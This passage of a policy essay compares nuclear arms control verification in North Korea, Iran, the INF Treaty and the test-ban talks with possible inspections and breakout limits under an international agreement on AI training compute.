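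Sanctions gave other governments something to bargain with. At Hanoi in 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon in return for relief, an offer he would have been unlikely to make if the sanctions did little harm. They may also have slowed the weapons programme, though nobody can say by how much. They did not stop it, and North Korea's stock of weapons material kept growing. When eleven countries and the European Union reaffirmed the sanctions in October 2026, North Korea replied that pressure would not change its position as a nuclear weapons state, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

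### Iran after the bombing

Israel and the United States used force against Iran while it was still in the NPT. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to an inspection. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that the agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and soon withdrew its staff for their safety.

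The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. They also left the agency unable to account for the uranium. By its estimate, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent. At 25 kilograms of uranium-235 a weapon, this was enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further:

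440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

Inspectors are supposed to check material like this often enough to detect a diversion within a month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for about 17 months.

Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, then partly resumed it. In September it agreed on inspection procedures with the agency in Cairo, but cancelled them on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding more reporting. By February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged site that held nuclear material, but none of the bombed ones. Iran said that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, answered that Iran could not make its obligations depend on the threats ending. He attended US-Iran talks on 26 February. Two days later a new war began, and nuclear sites were hit again, according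 to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held uranium. In the previous quarter, the agency had inspected only the power station at Bushehr. Iran's ambassador said that blaming his country for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The attacks did interrupt the inspections, but Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since then, and it had already ended their access to its centrifuge workshops in 2021.

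Iran has not left the NPT, although a withdrawal bill reached the presiding board of its parliament in September 2026 (Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026)). Vetogate, an Egyptian news site, reported that a member of the parliament's security committee said senior officials had ruled out withdrawal. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. If a state did this, its notice of withdrawal would come too late to warn other states before it had a weapon.

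The treaty's members have not managed a joint response. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure of that year's review conference mainly on a dispute over a paragraph about Iran.

### Twenty-nine days

Breakout is the use of retained equipment and knowledge to resume a forbidden activity after leaving or breaking an agreement. North Korea took more than three and a half years to get from its withdrawal to its first nuclear test. An AI developer could move much faster. If a state kept 100,000 H100-class chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it could perform 10^26 operations in

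10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

| Chips the state keeps | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for an equally capable model a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 48 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 12 hours |

The last column assumes that algorithms keep improving sixfold a year. The bottom row is optimistic for the state, because a million chips would not work together as efficiently as a smaller group. A developer would also need time for testing and further training. But the state could write the code and collect the data while still a member, without breaking any limit on training.

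A three-month notice period copied from the NPT would allow three such runs on 100,000 chips. It would help only if notice immediately triggered a pause of the large clusters and a final count of the chips. The state might refuse, as North Korea did in 1993, but the other parties could then respond to the refusal without waiting for evidence of a training run.

The other parties would have to detect the problem, decide what to do and make the response effective before the 29-day training run ends. Suppose detection takes 3 days, questions and a visit take 7, a decision takes 7 and the response takes 5. The run stops on day 22, about three-quarters of the way through, and the state keeps a partly trained model that may be nearly as capable as the finished one. Governments dealing with North Korea were usually slower than this.

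| What North Korea did or faced | Response | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of withdrawal, March 1993 | Security Council calls on it to comply | 60 |
| Public US accusation about uranium, October 2002 | KEDO suspends fuel oil | 29 |
| Seals cut, December 2002 | IAEA Board refers the case to the Council | 53 |
| Seals cut, December 2002 | Council meets and expresses concern | 109 |
| First nuclear test, October 2006 | Council imposes sanctions | 5 |

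The UN Security Council acted in five days when North Korea announced a nuclear test and instruments abroad recorded the explosion. A training run produces no comparable signal, so an AI dispute would probably begin more like the slower cases, with an ambiguous reading and an explanation from the accused state.

Stopping the chips also does not remove what the state has already learned or made. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. An agreement could require a departing state to delete the model, but inspectors could never confirm that no copy remained. The state's engineers would still remember the methods. A right of return would work better for chips delivered under the agreement, because they have serial numbers, though someone would still have to collect them. It would not cover chips the state had made itself,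 just as the French proposal would not have covered the reactor at Yongbyon.

### Keeping the chips out of reach

One remedy is to put most chips under joint control before any state leaves. They could be kept in a third country or in buildings that both sides guard. Iran similarly shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 nuclear deal. Under the agreements with North Korea, by contrast, spent fuel was still at Yongbyon in 2002 and again in 2009, and North Korea reprocessed it both times.

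The number of chips affected makes this hard to accept. If governments wanted 10^26 operations to take at least six months, a state could keep only about 16,000 H100-class chips for itself. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so more than 99 percent would have to leave the country or go behind shared locks. The United States would have to accept the same rule for an even larger stock. Shared locks on a state's own territory also offer limited protection, because its soldiers can enter the building and send the foreign guards home.

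Expiring licences would let owners keep their chips, but each chip would stop working unless its digital permission was renewed regularly. If a permission lasted ten days, 100,000 chips could perform at most 3.5 × 10^25 operations after the last renewal, about a third of the forbidden run. This is the only remedy that could reliably take effect within 29 days, because the other parties would only have to stop renewing permissions.

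Chip licensing depends on chips that their owners cannot tamper with, and Baker and colleagues doubt that these exist yet. The political objection is that whoever issues the licences could shut down the chips in a rival's hospitals and banks as well as those in its AI laboratories. The United States and China could each hold half of the key, but then either could shut down both countries' chips. A government that feared this would have a good reason to keep some unlicensed chips in reserve.

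### Cutting off supplies and agreeing penalties

A supply cut-off needs no new technology. Suppliers can end access to rented computing the same day, which would stop a training run on machines abroad. Ending chip sales would do much less, since a state that already had 100,000 chips could complete twelve training runs of 10^26 operations each in a year without buying another. Cutting off supply may even remove the state's last reason to comply. In 2002, four weeks after KEDO voted to suspend oil shipments, North Korea announced that it would restart its reactors.

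Parties could instead agree on penalties in advance, such as tariffs or frozen assets, to avoid negotiating them during the 29 days. The difficulty is deciding who can trigger them. If the Security Council has to vote, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto penalties against itself or an ally.

Under the 2015 Iran deal, no member of the UN Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. Any party other than Iran could report a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, a vote that any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the IAEA Board treats the old resolutions as back in force from 28 September. But Iran calls them "null and void", and the bombed sites remain closed to inspectors.

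For AI, the 30-day wait would be a day longer than the training run, but a shorter wait would leave less time to find out whether an alarm was false. The United States spent months securing a visit to the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, which turned out to be empty. Automatic penalties would have punished North Korea before anyone had looked. The parties could reduce this risk by first requiring the state to pause the suspected chips and imposing penalties only if it refused the pause or an inspection.

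Even an automatic penalty works only if governments are willing to apply it. The ban on North Korean workers had a clear deadline, but China and Russia let tens of thousands stay. Countries that penalized China or the United States would also bear economic costs and could face retaliation.

### Military threats

Bunn and Rhinelander write that in 1994 the United States was preparing to attack the reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon when Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang. The threat may have helped bring about the freeze that followed, but the United States was also offering reactors and oil, so it is impossible to say how much the threat helped.

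*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that major powers will use similar threats to deter one another from seizing control of advanced AI. They would threaten sabotage, which could begin with cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centres. A large data centre is easy to find and hard to defend, so an attacker could probably stop a training run there in less than 29 days.

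But the attacker could not be sure of destroying copies of the model stored elsewhere or chips it did not know about. It might also lose whatever monitoring was left, as happened in Iran. The most serious objection is that an attack could start a war, even if the suspicion behind it was wrong. The two countries with the most AI compute both have nuclear weapons, and a government might mistake an attack on its data centres for the start of a larger one.

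The threat is more credible against a small country without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally. But such a country would usually have to buy or rent its chips, so cutting off its supply or letting a licence lapse would often work at much less risk. Between the United States and China, each government's most credible threat may be to abandon its own limits if the other does. That could deter both if each feared an unrestricted race more than it wanted a lead. Carrying out the threat would not require a United Nations vote, but it would end the agreement.

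## How far does the comparison with North Korea hold?

North Korea is a single, extreme case. It also received foreign inspectors without sending any abroad. An AI agreement would probably centre on the United States and China, which have more secrets to protect and many more ways to check on each other. How much they can learn from North Korea depends on why inspections failed there and whether they worked better elsewhere.

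### Did the inspectors fail, or the governments?

One view is that governments, rather than inspectors, were at fault in North Korea. The inspectors caught the false declaration in 1992 and reported the broken seals in 2002, but both times governments could not agree on an effective response. If this explains the whole record, anyone designing an AI agreement should worry less about monitoring tools and more about how governments will respond to a reported violation.

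In *Hinge Points*, Hecker and Serbin reject what they describe as the conventional wisdom in Washington that North Korea always meant to build the bomb and negotiated only to gain time. If that view were right, no inspection could have stopped it. Hecker, a former Los Alamos director, visited North Korea every year from 2004 to 2010 at its government's invitation. He argues that its leaders pursued diplomacy and nuclear weapons at the same time, shifting their effort between the two. In his account, the country's founder, Kim Il Sung, seriously explored a long-term relationship with the United States after the Cold War, but wanted to negotiate from strength, which only the nuclear programme could provide.

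Washington kept demanding that North Korea choose between weapons and diplomacy. At several moments, which Hecker calls hinge points, the United States rejected or abandoned a flawed deal without working out what North Korea could build if there was no deal. He considers the break with the Agreed Framework the most important of these, according to a review in Responsible Statecraft (2023). He also faults North Korea for sometimes speeding up its weapons work before diplomacy had a chance to succeed.

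Hecker's account is more reliable on plutonium than on North Korea's motives. His hosts chose what to show him, and they wanted Washington to believe that their weapons were real. He sees the enrichment programme that North Korea pursued during the freeze as a hedge, but it is equally consistent with a plan to cheat from the start. He admits that nobody knows whether Kim Jong Un would ever give up his weapons, and suspects that Kim doesn't know either.

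His advice to compare a flawed deal with no deal applies whether North Korea was hedging or stalling. In either case, the freeze was worth having because it stopped plutonium production for eight years.

The governments' lack of firmness doesn't explain everything either, because firmer governments could not have acted against the hidden enrichment plant at Kangson unless their own intelligence services had found it.

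### Better records elsewhere

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed sixteen treaties of three types, looking for violations that each verification system had missed. It drew on treaty texts, a textbook on safeguards, and reports from the IAEA and the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

| Type of agreement | What verifiers watch | Known record |
|---|---|---|
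| Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons | Nuclear material and plants | Older safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria; newer ones have no known major failure |
| US-Soviet and US-Russian weapons limits | Missiles, bombers and warheads | One accusation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties with extensive inspections |
| Nuclear test bans | Explosions, using about 300 sensor stations | No clear violation; the sensors detected all six North Korean tests |

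The newer safeguards add an agreement called the Additional Protocol. The IAEA developed it after the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had worked on a bomb in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. It lets inspectors into many more kinds of site, usually with 24 hours' notice. North Korea never accepted it. Baker treats the Agreed Framework as an ordinary application of the older safeguards, but during the freeze inspectors had much less access than those safeguards normally give. North Korea's record is therefore weak evidence of how well strong verification would work.

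The strong systems have faced very few known attempts to cheat, so their good record is thin evidence. Suppose a system has caught three cheats out of three. A much weaker system, one that catches only 37 percent of cheats, would do equally well about one time in twenty:

0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05

Baker also concedes that the public would not know about a well-hidden weapons programme. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of safeguards had undeclared material or activities.

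Baker cites a count of seven states that sought nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT. Of these, only North Korea built any, and it did so after announcing its withdrawal from the treaty. Its case is therefore a poor guide to how inspections usually turn out, but a reasonable guide to what a state can do if it keeps refusing them.

Unlike North Korea, South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons. It dismantled the six it had built and joined the NPT in 1991. It disclosed the programme in March 1993, the same month North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. Baker credits South Africa's cooperation with helping the IAEA learn how to verify that a country has no undeclared nuclear plants. But South Africa had decided to disarm before the inspectors arrived, and neither the United States nor China has made a similar decision about AI.

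The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the 1987 US-Soviet ban on a class of missiles, is a closer match than North Korea. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. According to Baker, the inspectors stayed outside the factories, guarded the perimeter, measured or weighed whatever was large enough to contain a banned missile, and used an X-ray scanner when necessary.

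The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Inspectors could check which missile they had without opening it. Engineers working on AI verification would like a similarly narrow test for a training run.

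Mutual inspections can still end when relations collapse. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in August 2022. Six months later it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Both countries said they would respect the limits, but they no longer had inspections to confirm it. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

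The 2015 Iran deal shows that a distrusted state can accept strong inspections without inspecting anyone in return. Iran agreed to the Additional Protocol, to monitoring of its centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, and to advance approval of its nuclear purchases abroad. The United States left the deal in 2018, while the inspections were working. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran was still complying at first, according to IAEA reports, but reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified.

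### Counting inspection clauses

In April 2026, about 60 specialists and students spent two days at Uppsala University in Sweden analysing a database of arms control agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues sorted 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties, dated 1959 to 2015, by who carries out the inspections. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time, and an international body carried out inspections 4.9 percent of the time. In treaties with more members, the international share was 47.4 percent. International inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often.

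By this pattern, a purely US-Chinese agreement would use American and Chinese inspectors, while a wider one would need an international agency. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new agency that continuously monitors power, chip exports and cloud services, and makes visits when something looks wrong. Their figures cover what negotiators chose but don't measure how well those choices worked.

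*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. The score combines six features, including the number of mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, and whether inspections start automatically.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran deal | 48.82 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
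| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |

Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher for verification on average than those on low-risk ones, but with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues conclude that political symmetry, meaning that both sides have equal reason and ability to demand inspections, explains strong verification better than danger does. The Iran deal fits this conclusion poorly, since it has the fourth-highest score although Iran inspected nobody. Sanctions relief may have made up for the lack of symmetry. The scores also depend on the team's choice of features and weights. The Antarctic Treaty, for example, scores near the bottom even though its leading members may inspect any station there at any time.

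### Chips and plutonium

Both nuclear and AI technology have civilian uses, but nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is. Chips that train a medical model look no different from chips that train a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI inspectors might have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while chemical weapons inspectors look for a substance. A compute limit avoids that judgement by counting operations, but the count is only loosely related to danger.

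Fujimoto and Benz report three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified in 2023. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear weapons development. AI is also digital, and it changes much faster than nuclear weapons technology.

Private ownership is probably the least serious of the three. Safeguards already cover privately owned nuclear plants, and Baker's history includes complaints that AI companies would recognise. Japan wanted especially strict secrecy rules for inspectors. Nuclear-armed states offered to open their commercial plants to inspection because other countries feared that inspections would put their own industries at a disadvantage.

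The pace of change in AI is a much bigger problem. States began to apply comprehensive safeguards in the early 1970s, but the Additional Protocol did not begin to fix their main weakness until the late 1990s, and each country had to accept it separately. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI at 6 to 24 months, so a compute agreement could need its first revision before every signatory had ratified it.

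The size of the controlled items favours AI inspectors, at least for now. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, which a person could carry. A server holding eight H100 chips weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so the servers for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations, with its 29,000 chips, would weigh

29,000 ÷ 8 × 130 ≈ 470,000 kilograms

or 470 tonnes, though better algorithms will shrink that figure. The finished model is far easier to hide than plutonium.

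The effect of a single violation is harder to compare. A country with no nuclear weapons changes its position completely if it hides enough material for one. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union could each keep 1,600 missiles and bombers, so hiding another 50 would have added only 3 percent. Inspectors could therefore tolerate larger errors under START I than in North Korea.

A forbidden training run might resemble either case. An agreement could survive one undetected run if rivals could catch up within months, but it might become worthless if the first state to train the model could use it to stay ahead permanently. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, sees this as the limit of the nuclear analogy. Some Cold War treaties worked partly because both sides accepted rough equality and knew that each could destroy the other. An AI race that one side could win permanently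 might offer no such basis for restraint. Daley therefore borrows arms control's methods for handling inspections and secrets, but not its theory of why rivals agree to limits.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues give a different reason for scepticism. They think the political conditions for independently verified agreements have disappeared. Of 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021, nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. For autonomous weapons, they suggest that willing states go ahead without the great powers, as 111 countries did when they signed a ban on cluster munitions. This approach would do little to limit compute, because most of it is in the United States and China.

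Fujimoto and Benz defend the nuclear comparison but admit that it is imperfect. They argue that the stakes are similar, that nuclear arms control offers the longest record of rival superpowers verifying agreements, and that AI researchers already understand nuclear deterrence. The verification record is their best argument. Researchers' familiarity with deterrence makes the comparison easier to explain without making it accurate.

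Baker responds to the likely objections to AI inspections, mainly secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent. Nuclear negotiators overcame similar objections, and Baker thinks AI negotiators could too if engineers first developed secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Engineers have not yet met this demanding condition.

Baker also recommends starting with an incomplete system that can grow. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before extending inspections to long-range ones. In North Korea, by contrast, the inspectors' mandate shrank with each new arrangement.

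### Which state would refuse?

North Korea's 1992 declaration with South Korea provided for each country to inspect the other, but the two governments never agreed on how to carry out the inspections. After that, North Korea could expect rewards for admitting inspectors, but not information about its rivals.

In a US-Chinese agreement, a government that shut out inspectors would risk losing access to the other side's data centres. Each government would also have to host inspectors, which would give it a reason to write rules it could accept. But a great power can refuse inspections with less fear of punishment than North Korea could. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request special inspections of a suspected violator that has a powerful patron. The United States and China need no patron, and each can veto action by the Security Council.

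The United States might refuse, rather than China. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention to protect companies' secrets. American companies have the strongest AI models, so they have the most to lose from a careless or dishonest inspector.

Daley considers a modest agreement in which each country declares large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, without any cap. Each gives up some secrecy in return for warning of what the other is doing. A country that expected to win a lasting lead would have little reason to accept, because early warning would mainly help its rival, so either country might turn out to be the noncooperative one.

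North Korea appears to be a minor AI power, though outsiders know very little about its computing. In November 2026 it showed what seems to be its first AI chatbot, which answers science and technology questions in Korean and English (Dunya News, *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition*, 2026). Researchers at Kim Il Sung University and a software company in Pyongyang built it (The News International, *North Korea unveils ‘Fountain of Wisdom’ AI chatbot with strict limits*, 2026). *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an on-screen warning against questions with "socio-political content".

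None of these accounts gives a number of chips or explains who trained the underlying model. A small model with downloadable weights can run on a single chip, so the chatbot is not evidence of a large data centre.

North Korean hackers also exploit AI tools made elsewhere. Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, reports that Google linked a suspected North Korean group to such attacks on cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. For now, North Korea looks more likely to steal or rent advanced AI than to train it, and a limit on large training runs would not stop theft or rental.

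### Three inspections or seven?

No system of inspections removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. The talks that led to the 1963 test ban treaty show how political that decision is. Instruments could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about how many visits to allow.

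TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted twenty. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send spies. In February 1963, the United States reduced its demand to seven, and the Soviet Union again spoke of two or three.

The American numbers had some scientific basis. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explains the rule that he used as chief negotiator:

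inspections per year = unidentified events ÷ 5

Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such events a year in their country, which would have meant twelve inspections. American scientists counted more, and the United States would have accepted at most twenty inspections. Dean told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that better instruments might reduce that number to between eight and ten. He also argued that three inspections would in practice mean one, because a government would always want to keep some in reserve.

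The rule included no explanation of why one event in five was enough. Suppose there were 60 unidentified events a year, inspectors chose among them at random, and a visit to the site of a nuclear test always revealed it.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single hidden test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 percent | 23 percent |
| 7 | 12 percent | 47 percent |
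| 12 | 20 percent | 69 percent |
| 20 | 33 percent | 88 percent |

Inspectors would do better in practice, because they would start with the most suspicious events. But no calculation can determine whether a 23 percent chance is too low or a 47 percent chance is high enough, because that depends on how much a few secret tests would help the cheating party and how much it would fear being caught.

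American officials disagreed about a full ban on nuclear tests. Goodby recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that the CIA doubted anyone could verify one, while the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, supported it. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff said they would oppose any treaty that did not permit tests too small to detect. Some objections came as much from a wish to continue testing as from doubts about seismic detection.

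A misunderstanding made things worse. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets came away from two conversations with Dean believing he had offered two to four inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Kennedy in December 1962 to accept. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and his aide confirmed it.

By July 1963 Khrushchev was refusing all inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then agreed within days to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout from their tests, but the United States began preparing larger underground tests the following month.

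Governments making an AI agreement would similarly have to decide the smallest undeclared training run they wanted to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. If 1 percent of a country's chips held evidence of a forbidden run, raising the chance of finding it from 95 to 99 percent would take about 460 random checks instead of 300, and each extra check could expose more of the owner's secrets.

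Daley warns that these demands can reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better AI analysis may not help, because software that finds a hidden training run can also reveal other secrets in the same data.

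Daley suggests that a panel both sides trust should test ways of cheating before negotiating positions become fixed, then publish how often inspectors would miss them. A group of scientists did similar work for a complete nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Daley wants the AI tests to run in short cycles that researchers can revise, and thinks they could begin unofficially.
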